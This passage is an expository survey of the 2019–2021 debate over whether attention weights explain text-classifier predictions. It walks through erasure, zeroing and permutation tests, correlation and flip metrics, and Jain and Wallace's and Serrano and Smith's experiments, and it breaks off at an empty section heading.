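# Token erasure tests and the dispute over attention weights as explanations

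## What would it take for attention weights to explain a prediction?

Many language models compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 across the items in a sequence. Each item is usually a token (a word or a piece of one). The model multiplies each item's vector by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum in later computation. Because the weights are easy to extract and display as shading over a text, researchers for years presented them as explanations of a model's predictions, with darker shading on the words that had supposedly mattered more. From 2019 on, several groups tested this reading, often by removing a token or its weight and measuring how much the output changed. The debate over their results grew so large and scattered that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues wrote an introduction to it, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022).

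### A text classifier with attention

Attention came into language processing through translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted to spare their model from squeezing a whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, so for each word of the translation it computes a fresh set of weights over the source words. Most of the 2019 experiments concerned something simpler, a classifier that takes a text and outputs a probability for each class, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The standard version, as Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set it out, works like this:

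1. An embedding table supplies a vector for each of the $T$ tokens. At this point the vector for "waste" is the same in every text.
2. An encoder turns these into new vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. Typically it is a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, so that $h_t$ carries information about the words on either side of token $t$ as well as about the token. Such a vector is a contextualised representation.
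3. A small learned function gives each $h_t$ a score. In a common form, $s_t = c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$, where training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $c$.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(s_k)}$$

5. The model takes the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

6. An output layer converts $h_\alpha$ into class probabilities.

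In question answering and in tasks that compare two sentences, the score also depends on a vector for the question or the second sentence, but the rest is the same.

Suppose the text is "what a waste" and the scores are 0, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 7.4, so the weights are roughly 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the sum $h_\alpha$ consists mostly of $h_3$. A display of the weights would shade "waste" dark and the other two words pale. But the 0.79 is the weight on $h_3$, which also contains some information from "what" and "a".

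### From heatmap to ranking

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their attention weights as a grid, with the English source words along one side and the French translation along the other, and took the bright cells to mark the source positions that were more important for each French word. In translation, a reader can check the grid against the meanings of the words. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", which reverses the word order, and the bright cells correctly follow the reversal.

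A classifier outputs one label for the whole text, so it offers no such check. Researchers carried the habit of reading the weights over to classifiers anyway. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a classifier with one set of weights over words and another over sentences, and described the weights as a way of treating more and less important content differently. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but they limited the remark to tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the model aligns inputs with outputs. Jain and Wallace left out that limit when they quoted the sentence as the common view in the field, though they acknowledged that one of them had himself contributed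 to that view by presenting attention as a source of interpretability.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, illustrate the use of attention weights as explanations with a heatmap over a negative film review. The weight on "waste" stands out, and the model's output is 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. A reader could easily conclude that "waste" is largely why. Serrano and Smith make this inference testable by treating the heatmap as a ranking, in which an item $i$ with a higher weight than item $j$ was more important than $j$ to the model's output.

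### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap that ranks "waste" highest can look right even if the model's prediction didn't depend on that word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that the literature often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model's output depended on, and it can have either property without the other. In the case that worries them, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If that explanation is persuasive but wrong about the program, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

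Asking people to rate an explanation, or measuring whether it helps them at their work, cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

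The last step is to test the explanation against the model. If a heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, erasing the parts with high weights should change the output a good deal, and erasing the parts with low weights should change it little. Jain and Wallace add that putting the weights on quite different tokens should change the prediction too. Both expectations assume that each part of the input contributes separately, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. They also doubt that any explanation will pass every such test on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which task, than whether it is faithful at all.

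### Deleting, zeroing and permuting

Li and colleagues introduced the general method, which was to erase parts of a neural model's input or internal vectors (single dimensions, hidden units, whole words) and record how the probability of the correct answer changed. They scored a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is erased, averaged over the examples that contain it. In a bidirectional recurrent model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, "masterpiece" scored highest. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a sentence that called a film flat apart from a revelatory performance. Another was "skip", in a review that advised readers to skip work to see the film. Li and colleagues used erasure here to find the model's mistakes, and their analysis did not involve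 attention weights.

An erasure test removes part of the input or of an internal representation and measures the change in output. Token deletion and attention zeroing are the two kinds that matter for attention weights. A third intervention, attention permutation, reassigns the weights without removing anything. The table applies all three interventions to "what a waste", whose tokens have attention weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79.

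| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token deletion | The text; the encoder runs again, so the remaining tokens get new vectors and new weights | The model's learned parameters | The model processes "what a" from the beginning |
| Attention zeroing | The chosen weights become 0, and the others grow in proportion until they sum to 1 | The text, the encoder's vectors and the learned parameters | The weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0 |
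| Attention permutation | Which vector gets which weight, at random | The text, the encoder's vectors, the learned parameters and the weight values themselves | The weights might become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 |

Serrano and Smith chose zeroing because it isolates the attention layer from the encoder below it. They rescale the surviving weights because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and the output might then reflect the shrinkage more than the loss of the item. They acknowledge that their test is a low bar. Zeroing tests whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector $h_t$ to the layers above, but not how $h_t$ relates to the word printed in the heatmap. Deletion tests the importance of the word itself, but it also changes everything downstream of the word. In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffle each text's weights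 100 times and take the median change in output, so that one unusual shuffle does not determine the result.

### How far did the output move?

Each of these interventions yields two outputs to compare, one from before and one from after. The simplest measure is total variation distance. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

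If a classifier's output changes from 90% positive and 10% negative to 60% positive and 40% negative, the distance is 0.3. The distance runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. When they have no overlap, $m_i$ is half of $p_i$ wherever $p_i$ is above zero, and likewise for $q_i$, so every logarithm is $\log 2$ and the divergence is about 0.69, its maximum for any number of items. In their 2019 papers, Jain and Wallace use it to compare attention heatmaps and use total variation distance to compare outputs, while Serrano and Smith use it to compare outputs.

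The coarsest measure is the decision flip, a change in which class has the highest probability. It matches what a user of the classifier would notice, but it depends heavily on the model's original probabilities. In a two-class task, if the predicted class falls from 51% to 49%, the decision flips even though the total variation distance is only 0.02. A fall from 99% to 55% doesn't flip the decision, although the distance is 0.44.

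### Other measures of importance

Judging a heatmap's implied ranking of tokens requires other rankings to compare it with. Leave-one-out importance provides one by measuring how much the output changes when a single token is deleted. Jain and Wallace measure that change as total variation distance, $\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y(x_{-t}), \hat y(x))$, where $x_{-t}$ is the text without token $t$. A 200-token review takes 201 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

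Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change in a token's input or in its attention weight. Jain and Wallace differentiate the output with respect to the input entry that marks the word as present, holding the attention weights fixed, and take the absolute value. Serrano and Smith differentiate the probability of the top class with respect to each attention weight $\alpha_t$. A gradient describes tiny changes around the actual input, whereas a deletion is a large change, so the two can disagree in these highly nonlinear models. Both papers compare the attention ranking with alternatives, but neither treats those alternatives as the truth about importance. If the influential items repeatedly come earlier in another ranking, the attention ranking was a poor guide to them.

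Scores for single tokens are also limited because they estimate each word's contribution as though the other words had no effect on it. Li and colleagues had already looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. An exact search was impractical because their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a text of that length has more than $10^{36}$ subsets. They instead trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the deletions, rewarding it only when the label changed, and more when it deleted fewer words. The sets it finds are approximations, and smaller ones may exist.

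Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used the count to compare rankings instead of searching for the best set. Words are deleted in order, most important first, until the predicted class changes. The share of the text deleted by then is the switching point, and a lower figure means a better ranking. For a small neural network on film reviews, the switching point averaged 68% for a random order and about 6% for orders from single-word deletion and from gradients. For telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, the figures were 89%, 27% and 22%, respectively. Nguyen suggests this is probably because a few strong words can reveal a reviewer's opinion, whereas evidence about a topic tends to be spread over many. The switching point also rises with the model's confidence, so rankings can be compared fairly only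 on the same model and texts. Neither classifier in the study used attention, but Serrano and Smith applied the counting method to attention weights a year later.

Nguyen also asked crowdworkers to guess the classifier's output from the highlighted words, and found only a moderate link between their success and the deletion measures. In one example, the classifier predicted Christianity for an email from the atheism group, and the highlighted words included "thanks", "question" and "seminary". The explanation did well on the deletion test because deleting a small share of the text flipped the prediction, but most workers wrongly guessed that the classifier had predicted atheism.

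The last two measures work with probabilities instead of flips. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, score a set of tokens $r$ that an explanation ranks as most important. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

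$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model gets only those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction weakened when its supposed grounds went. With sufficiency, despite the name, low is good: the chosen tokens were nearly enough by themselves. If a model gives 0.95 to "negative" on a whole review, 0.40 without the top tokens and 0.90 on the top tokens alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05.

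Both scores depend on how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that human annotators marked in that dataset, or average the scores over cut-offs at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. They also score random rankings, which on film reviews with the averaged cut-offs reach a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. Since removing random words or keeping only random words also lowers the probability, an attention ranking's scores count in its favour only if its comprehensiveness is higher and its sufficiency lower than those of a random ranking.

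## Do attention weights match other importance measures, and does shuffling them change the prediction?

Jain and Wallace open with the negative film review in which "waste" has the largest attention weight. They found different weights for this review, emphasizing "was" instead of "waste", that left the model's output at 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the output changed by a median of only 0.006. They then tested twelve datasets to see whether attention ranks words as other importance measures do, and whether different weights would have led to a different prediction.

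### Tasks and encoders

Seven of the datasets have two classes. Two of these cover sentiment in film reviews, with single sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and whole reviews in IMDB. In three others, the model must decide whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), and whether an article is world or business news (AG News). The last two are sets of hospital discharge summaries. In one, the model must decide whether the record carries the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether the patient's anaemia is acute or chronic.

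Four datasets are for question answering. One uses CNN news articles with the names of people and places replaced by codes, and the model chooses which of them fills a blank in a sentence. The other three come from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories in which the answer depends on one, two or three sentences. In the last dataset, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attention weights cover the words of the first sentence. Average text length ranges from 8 tokens in the simplest bAbI task to 2,188 in the anaemia summaries.

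Most of the experiments use a BiLSTM, a common bidirectional recurrent encoder whose vector for each word also depends on the surrounding words. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained models with what they call an averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding through one small layer separately, so the vector $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. They also used a convolutional encoder, whose vectors depend on windows of up to seven words. The simpler encoders performed about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering. Jain and Wallace tried two formulas for the attention scores and got comparable results, so the figures below are for the common form, which uses tanh.

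### Comparing the rankings

To compare two rankings of the same tokens, Jain and Wallace use a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of tokens and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). For a text of $n$ tokens without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose attention ranks the words of "a long dull film" in the order dull, film, long, a, while leave-one-out importance gives dull, long, film, a. The rankings agree on five of the six word pairs and disagree on one, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A tau of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance.

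For each text, Jain and Wallace calculated tau between attention and gradients and between attention and leave-one-out importance, then averaged each over the texts in each class. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while its weight stayed at the value in the heatmap. When they left a word out, the attention weights changed too.

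The table gives a selection of the averages from the May 2019 preprint.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, class 0 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, class 0 | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups, class 0 | 115 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News, class 0 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
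| Diabetes, class 0 | 1,858 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI, class 0 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

With the BiLSTM, no average in the full results exceeds 0.47, and the average for newsgroup posts in class 0 is close to chance. In the conference version of the paper, Jain and Wallace report different numbers but much the same pattern. The IMDB values are 0.44, 0.34 and 0.67, and the newsgroup values are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.79. The largest difference is in SNLI, where the class 0 correlation between attention and leave-one-out falls from 0.44 to 0.16. In the bAbI task with two supporting sentences, both BiLSTM correlations drop to about zero.

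Jain and Wallace also report the share of texts in which the correlation is statistically significant. For class 0 of the newsgroup posts, the share is 31% with gradients and 28% with leave-one-out. For the diabetes summaries it is 100%, mostly because they are long. With nearly two thousand tokens, even a weak correlation is easy to tell from zero.

The high figures for the averaging encoder follow largely from how that model works. If $y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$ is the output, with $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability and $\theta$ the output layer's parameters, then with attention held fixed the gradient for the word at position $t$ is

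$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)\;\alpha_t\;\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is one of the factors. Deleting a word from such a classifier leaves the other words' vectors and scores unchanged, so it has the same effect as zeroing that word's weight, and the weighted sum shifts by $\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}(h_\alpha - h_t)$. Both measures therefore tend to be large where the attention weight is large. The last column is best read as a check that the test can detect agreement where it should exist. With the BiLSTM, each word also affects the output through the vectors at other positions, so these formulas no longer hold.

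In the preprint, Jain and Wallace play down the averaging encoder, arguing that insight into such a simple model is of little use. That seems too hasty for text classification, where they report that the encoder performed about as well as the BiLSTM.

### Do irrelevant tokens lower the correlation?

Kendall's tau counts every pair of tokens equally, although most tokens in a long text have little to do with the prediction. An IMDB review of average length has 179 tokens, which form 15,931 pairs, and only 11% of those pairs include any of the top ten tokens. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly on which ten tokens mattered most, and in what order, but ranked the other 169 independently at random, tau would be about 0.11, even though someone comparing the ten darkest words in each heatmap would see no disagreement.

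Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness in the measure, but reply that irrelevant tokens should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance just as much, which isn't what they found. With the BiLSTM, the tau between gradients and leave-one-out was on average about 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. Leave-one-out importance agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. They also point out that the tau between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM, even though the datasets were the same and so contained just as many irrelevant words.

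The reply shows that tau can be well above the BiLSTM figures on these texts, but it's less convincing as evidence that attention gets the important words wrong. Gradients and leave-one-out importance both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they may rank even the unimportant words similarly, while attention ranks them differently. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on only the top few tokens. They did not test this because they would have needed a principled way to choose how many top tokens to compare, and a way to correlate two lists that may contain different words.

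Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, tried to fill that gap. They used a variant of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, and treated the tokens with non-zero weights as the most important. They reported that attention agreed strongly with other importance measures on those tokens, but later traced the result to a bug in the correlation code, so it is not evidence for attention. Their rerun of the original test, which used new code and ordinary attention weights on SST and IMDB, is still informative. The average correlations were 0.19 to 0.32 with gradients and 0.17 to 0.25 with leave-one-out, somewhat lower than the originals.

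Even if irrelevant tokens had no effect, a low correlation between two rankings would show only that they differ, not which of them is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that they don't regard gradients or leave-one-out importance as the ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They argue that attention agrees poorly with several reasonable measures, and that this should give practitioners pause.

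That argument depends on the other measures agreeing with each other, and later work makes this doubtful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of BiLSTM on five datasets and compared attention with five newer methods for scoring the importance of tokens. The average tau was 0.18 between attention and the newer methods, but only 0.35 among the newer methods themselves. Some of that agreement comes from methods with closely related algorithms. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, is less closely related to the others, and on SNLI its tau with the other four ranged from 0.16 to 0.22. Attention's tau with the five methods there ranged from 0.25 to 0.32, so by this standard attention was a better explanation than LIME.

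Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is largely uninformative about the quality of an explanation. If there is one ideal ranking of the tokens, at most one of these methods can be close to it. But a ranking reduces a complicated computation to an ordered list, and there may be several equally good ways to do that, in which case methods could disagree while all being faithful. Their results weaken the inference from Jain and Wallace's correlations to the claim that attention is not an explanation. They don't contradict the correlations themselves, and attention's average agreement with the newer methods is even lower than most of the figures in the table.

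### Shuffling the weights

The permutation test doesn't need a second importance measure. Jain and Wallace shuffle each text's attention weights 100 times and look only at the median change in the output.

A small change in the prediction after shuffling means little if the original weights were nearly equal, because shuffling then barely changes them. Jain and Wallace therefore plot the median change in the prediction against the largest attention weight in the text. The most informative texts are those in which one token has most of the weight. A reader of the heatmap would conclude that this token decided the prediction. Almost every shuffle moves the large weight to another token, so if that conclusion were correct, the prediction should usually change a good deal.

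Jain and Wallace found many texts where the maximum attention weight was large but shuffling the weights produced only a small median change in the prediction. They describe this as common in most of their datasets, but show it only in plots, without a percentage. The convolutional encoder also produced such texts.

Small changes in a probability are hard to interpret when it is close to 0 or 1. In the "waste" review, the output was 0.01 and the median change was 0.006. If the output rose from 0.01 to 0.016, the score from which the model computes the probability would have risen by about 0.48. The same rise would take an output of 0.50 to about 0.62. So shuffling the weights may have had more effect inside the model than one would guess from the 0.006 change. But the prediction was negative by a wide margin with both the original and the shuffled weights, and anyone who uses a heatmap to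 credit "waste" with the negative verdict has to account for that.

### Searching for a different heatmap

A random shuffle will rarely hit on the most different weights that give the same output. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for them directly, and they call the results adversarial attention. For each text they look for $k$ alternative sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that are as far as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and from one another:

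$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how far the output may move. It is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and many tiny changes can add up to a larger distance. The search uses gradient-based optimisation with a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance, while the encoder's vectors and the model's parameters stay fixed. For each text, Jain and Wallace report the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the alternatives that stay within the tolerance.

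If the weights on "what a waste" are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, swapping the first and last gives "what" a weight of 0.79. The divergence between the old and new weights is about 0.29, less than half the maximum of 0.69 for heatmaps with no overlap.

For many texts, the search reached values close to that maximum. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for it to fail when the original weights were concentrated on a single token. Every dataset had many texts where one token had a high weight, yet very different weights produced essentially the same output.

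Some of their examples are more persuasive than others. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces one from the simplest bAbI task. The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights emphasise "garden" in Sandra's sentence, the adversarial weights emphasise it in John's, and the output changes by only 0.003. But the correct answer is "garden", and the emphasis has only moved from one occurrence to another, so it isn't surprising that the output barely changed. The move from "waste" to "was" is harder to dismiss, because "was" has no negative meaning.

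### The diabetes summaries

In one dataset, the weights behaved as a reader of heatmaps would expect, but only when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. When the model predicted no diabetes, such weights were easy to find.

Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few tokens in the summaries are highly reliable signs of diabetes. Moving attention away from those tokens lowers the predicted probability of diabetes. In a summary without them, no particular token matters much, so different attention weights give about the same prediction. They call the diabetes result the exception rather than the rule. If their conjecture is right, the same result will probably appear in other tasks where a handful of words determine the answer.

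Kendall's tau barely reflects any of this. In the preprint, attention's average correlation with both gradients and leave-one-out is 0.38 for the positive diabetes class, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 for the negative class. In the conference version, the two classes differ by at most 0.04. A summary of 1,858 tokens has about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 1% include any of the top ten tokens, so a few decisive words can barely affect the average. This supports the objection about irrelevant tokens. The class in which attention did best under shuffling has about the same tau as several classes in which, according to Jain and Wallace, it did badly. A tau of around 0.4 is therefore weak evidence against a heatmap, and the case against attention rests more on the results with shuffled and adversarial weights.

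### How much the alternative heatmaps prove

Those results also have limits, several of which Jain and Wallace concede. They tested only a few common forms of attention, and others might behave differently. They also left out tasks such as translation, in which the model produces a sequence of words, though they think people care more about explanations for classification tasks.

A more basic limit is that Jain and Wallace chose the adversarial weights by optimisation, separately for each text. They acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce such weights. In a reply later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that adjusting weights one text at a time does not yield a model that would produce such explanations. The search shows that the output layer would have produced the same prediction with very different weights, but not that training could have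 led to a model with those weights.

Both heatmaps may also be right. A long negative review may contain several sufficient reasons for a negative verdict, and a model could rely on any of them. In the preprint, Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. The conference version drops that sentence and calls the original heatmap misleading insofar as other weights would have yielded an equivalent prediction. There, they say that the model should highlight all plausible explanations when there are several, but accept that someone else might be satisfied with one that is sufficient. By that more lenient standard, finding a second heatmap doesn't refute the first, but it does rule out the inference that the model made its prediction because its weights fell on those particular words and no others.

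## How many highly attended items must be removed before the decision changes?

Serrano and Smith tested attention weights by removing them, rather than mostly rearranging them as Jain and Wallace had. They counted how many of the most heavily weighted items they had to remove before a classifier's decision changed, and checked whether removing items in a different order would have changed it sooner.

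### Twenty-four classifiers

Serrano and Smith used four datasets with five or ten classes, whereas most of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets had two. In Yahoo Answers, the model sorts questions by topic, and in the other three it predicts a review's rating.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Texts in the test set | Accuracy, hierarchical recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
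| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 | 74.6% |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 | 50.3% |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 | 56.9% |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 | 63.0% |

Half of the models are hierarchical attention networks, a design by Yang and colleagues with separate attention weights for words and sentences. The other half are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith trained each kind on four datasets with three encoder options: a bidirectional recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes in at most two neighbours on either side, or no encoder. This makes 24 models, 16 of which have an encoder.

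They removed items by setting their attention weights to zero, only in the last attention layer. The items are therefore words in a flat model but whole sentences in a hierarchical model, so the hierarchical results don't apply to the shading of words within a sentence.

The low accuracy on reviews doesn't invalidate the test, because an explanation can be faithful to a wrong answer. However, a change from a rating of 8 to a rating of 9 counts as a decision flip just as much as a change from 8 to 1. With so many neighbouring classes, one would expect flips to come easily.

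### Removing the item with the highest weight

The simplest test compares the item with the highest weight, $i^*$, with another item $r$ picked at random from the same text. Serrano and Smith remove each one separately, measure how far the output moves from the original distribution $p$, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

Here $q_{\{i^*\}}$ and $q_{\{r\}}$ are the outputs after each removal. A positive value means that removing the top item had more effect.

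The value was positive for the vast majority of texts. Negative values were usually close to zero, and the two items in those cases usually had similar attention weights. The clearest exceptions were the hierarchical models on Yahoo Answers, where removing a random sentence sometimes had more effect than removing the top one, despite the random sentence's much lower weight.

This result supports attention less than it seems to. The shift in the weighted sum grows with the factor $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$, which is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01, so removing the top item would usually have more effect even if all the vectors were equally informative. The size of the difference in effect is more informative. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, many of the differences were still close to zero. They rose clearly only at larger gaps, which occur when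 one item has a very high weight.

Serrano and Smith also recorded whether each removal changed the decision. The table gives the percentage of texts with each outcome for the recurrent models.

| Model | Dataset | Both removals flip it | Only the top item does | Only the random item does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| Hierarchical | IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
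| Hierarchical | Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Hierarchical | Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |
| Flat | Yahoo Answers | 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| Flat | IMDB | 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.1 | 85.3 |
| Flat | Amazon | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 91.6 |
| Flat | Yelp | 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 91.4 |

If attention weights are a good guide to importance, texts where only removing the top item changes the decision should far outnumber texts where only removing a random item does. This holds for all the flat models, although a random word in a long text usually has a tiny weight, so removing it was unlikely to change the decision anyway. The difference is smallest for the hierarchical model on Amazon, where reviews average only about four sentences, so a random choice among the others has a fair chance of picking an important one.

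In at least 84% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising for the hierarchical models, which typically have ten or fewer sentences to weight. They suggest that several sentences may each carry enough evidence for the decision. These figures alone don't show whether attention picked the wrong item or removing any single item would have been too little.

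### A constructed example

This invented example shows how the item with the highest weight can be the wrong one to remove. A two-class model attends to four items and predicts "positive" when its score is above zero. Each item has an attention weight $\alpha_i$ and a contribution $v_i$, which is the score the model would give if all the weight were on that item. The model's score is $s = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.

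| Item | Weight $\alpha_i$ | Contribution $v_i$ | $\alpha_i v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.35 |

The total is 0.35, so the prediction is positive. Item 1 has half of the weight, but removing it makes the prediction stronger. The other weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is

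$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$$

Removing item 2 alone gives $(0.10 - 0.15 - 0.20)/0.7 \approx -0.36$, which flips the decision. Removing items in order of attention weight flips it after two removals, with a score of −1.75. The gradient of the score with respect to each weight is $v_i$, so removing items in gradient order starts with item 2 and flips the decision after one removal.

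Item 4 has the largest contribution in absolute value, but it supports the negative class, so removing it raises the score to 0.58. Serrano and Smith rank gradients from the most positive down, which puts item 4 last. Ranking by absolute value, as Jain and Wallace did in their correlations, would put it first.

Swapping the weights of items 1 and 2 gives a score of 0.71, so the decision doesn't flip. A permutation test that happened to try this swap would show no change of class, even though the decision depends on item 2, because the swap only gives item 2 more weight.

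The example also shows why rescaling matters. Suppose the output layer adds a constant of −0.3, so that the original score is 0.05. Removing item 1 and rescaling gives $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and the prediction is still positive. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would be only 0.25 and the score −0.05, so the decision would flip because the weighted sum shrank while the constant stayed the same.

### Removing items until the decision flips

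Removing items 1 and 2 together also flips the decision, but item 1 is unnecessary. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) excludes such cases with a definition from Martens and Provost's earlier work on document classification. In that definition, a set of words explains a decision if removing all of them changes the predicted class and removing only some of them does not. Serrano and Smith expect the top of a good importance ranking to come close to such a minimal set.

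To test this, they apply Nguyen's switching point to attention weights, removing items from the top of a ranking until the decision changes and recording the fraction removed. They compare four orders of removal:

- a random order
- attention weights, highest first
- the gradient with respect to each attention weight, highest first
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight, highest first

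Even if no other order does better than attention, a smaller flipping set that all four missed may still exist.

Sometimes the decision is unchanged with only one item left. Serrano and Smith then remove that item too and pass a vector of zeros to the output layer, so the resulting class doesn't depend on the text. If that class matches the model's original prediction, the decision may never change, and they exclude texts for which it never does. The excluded texts include some of the hardest decisions to flip, so the reported fractions probably understate how much one can remove without changing the decision. Serrano and Smith also exclude texts with a single item, since these have only one possible removal order.

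### Attention order against gradient order

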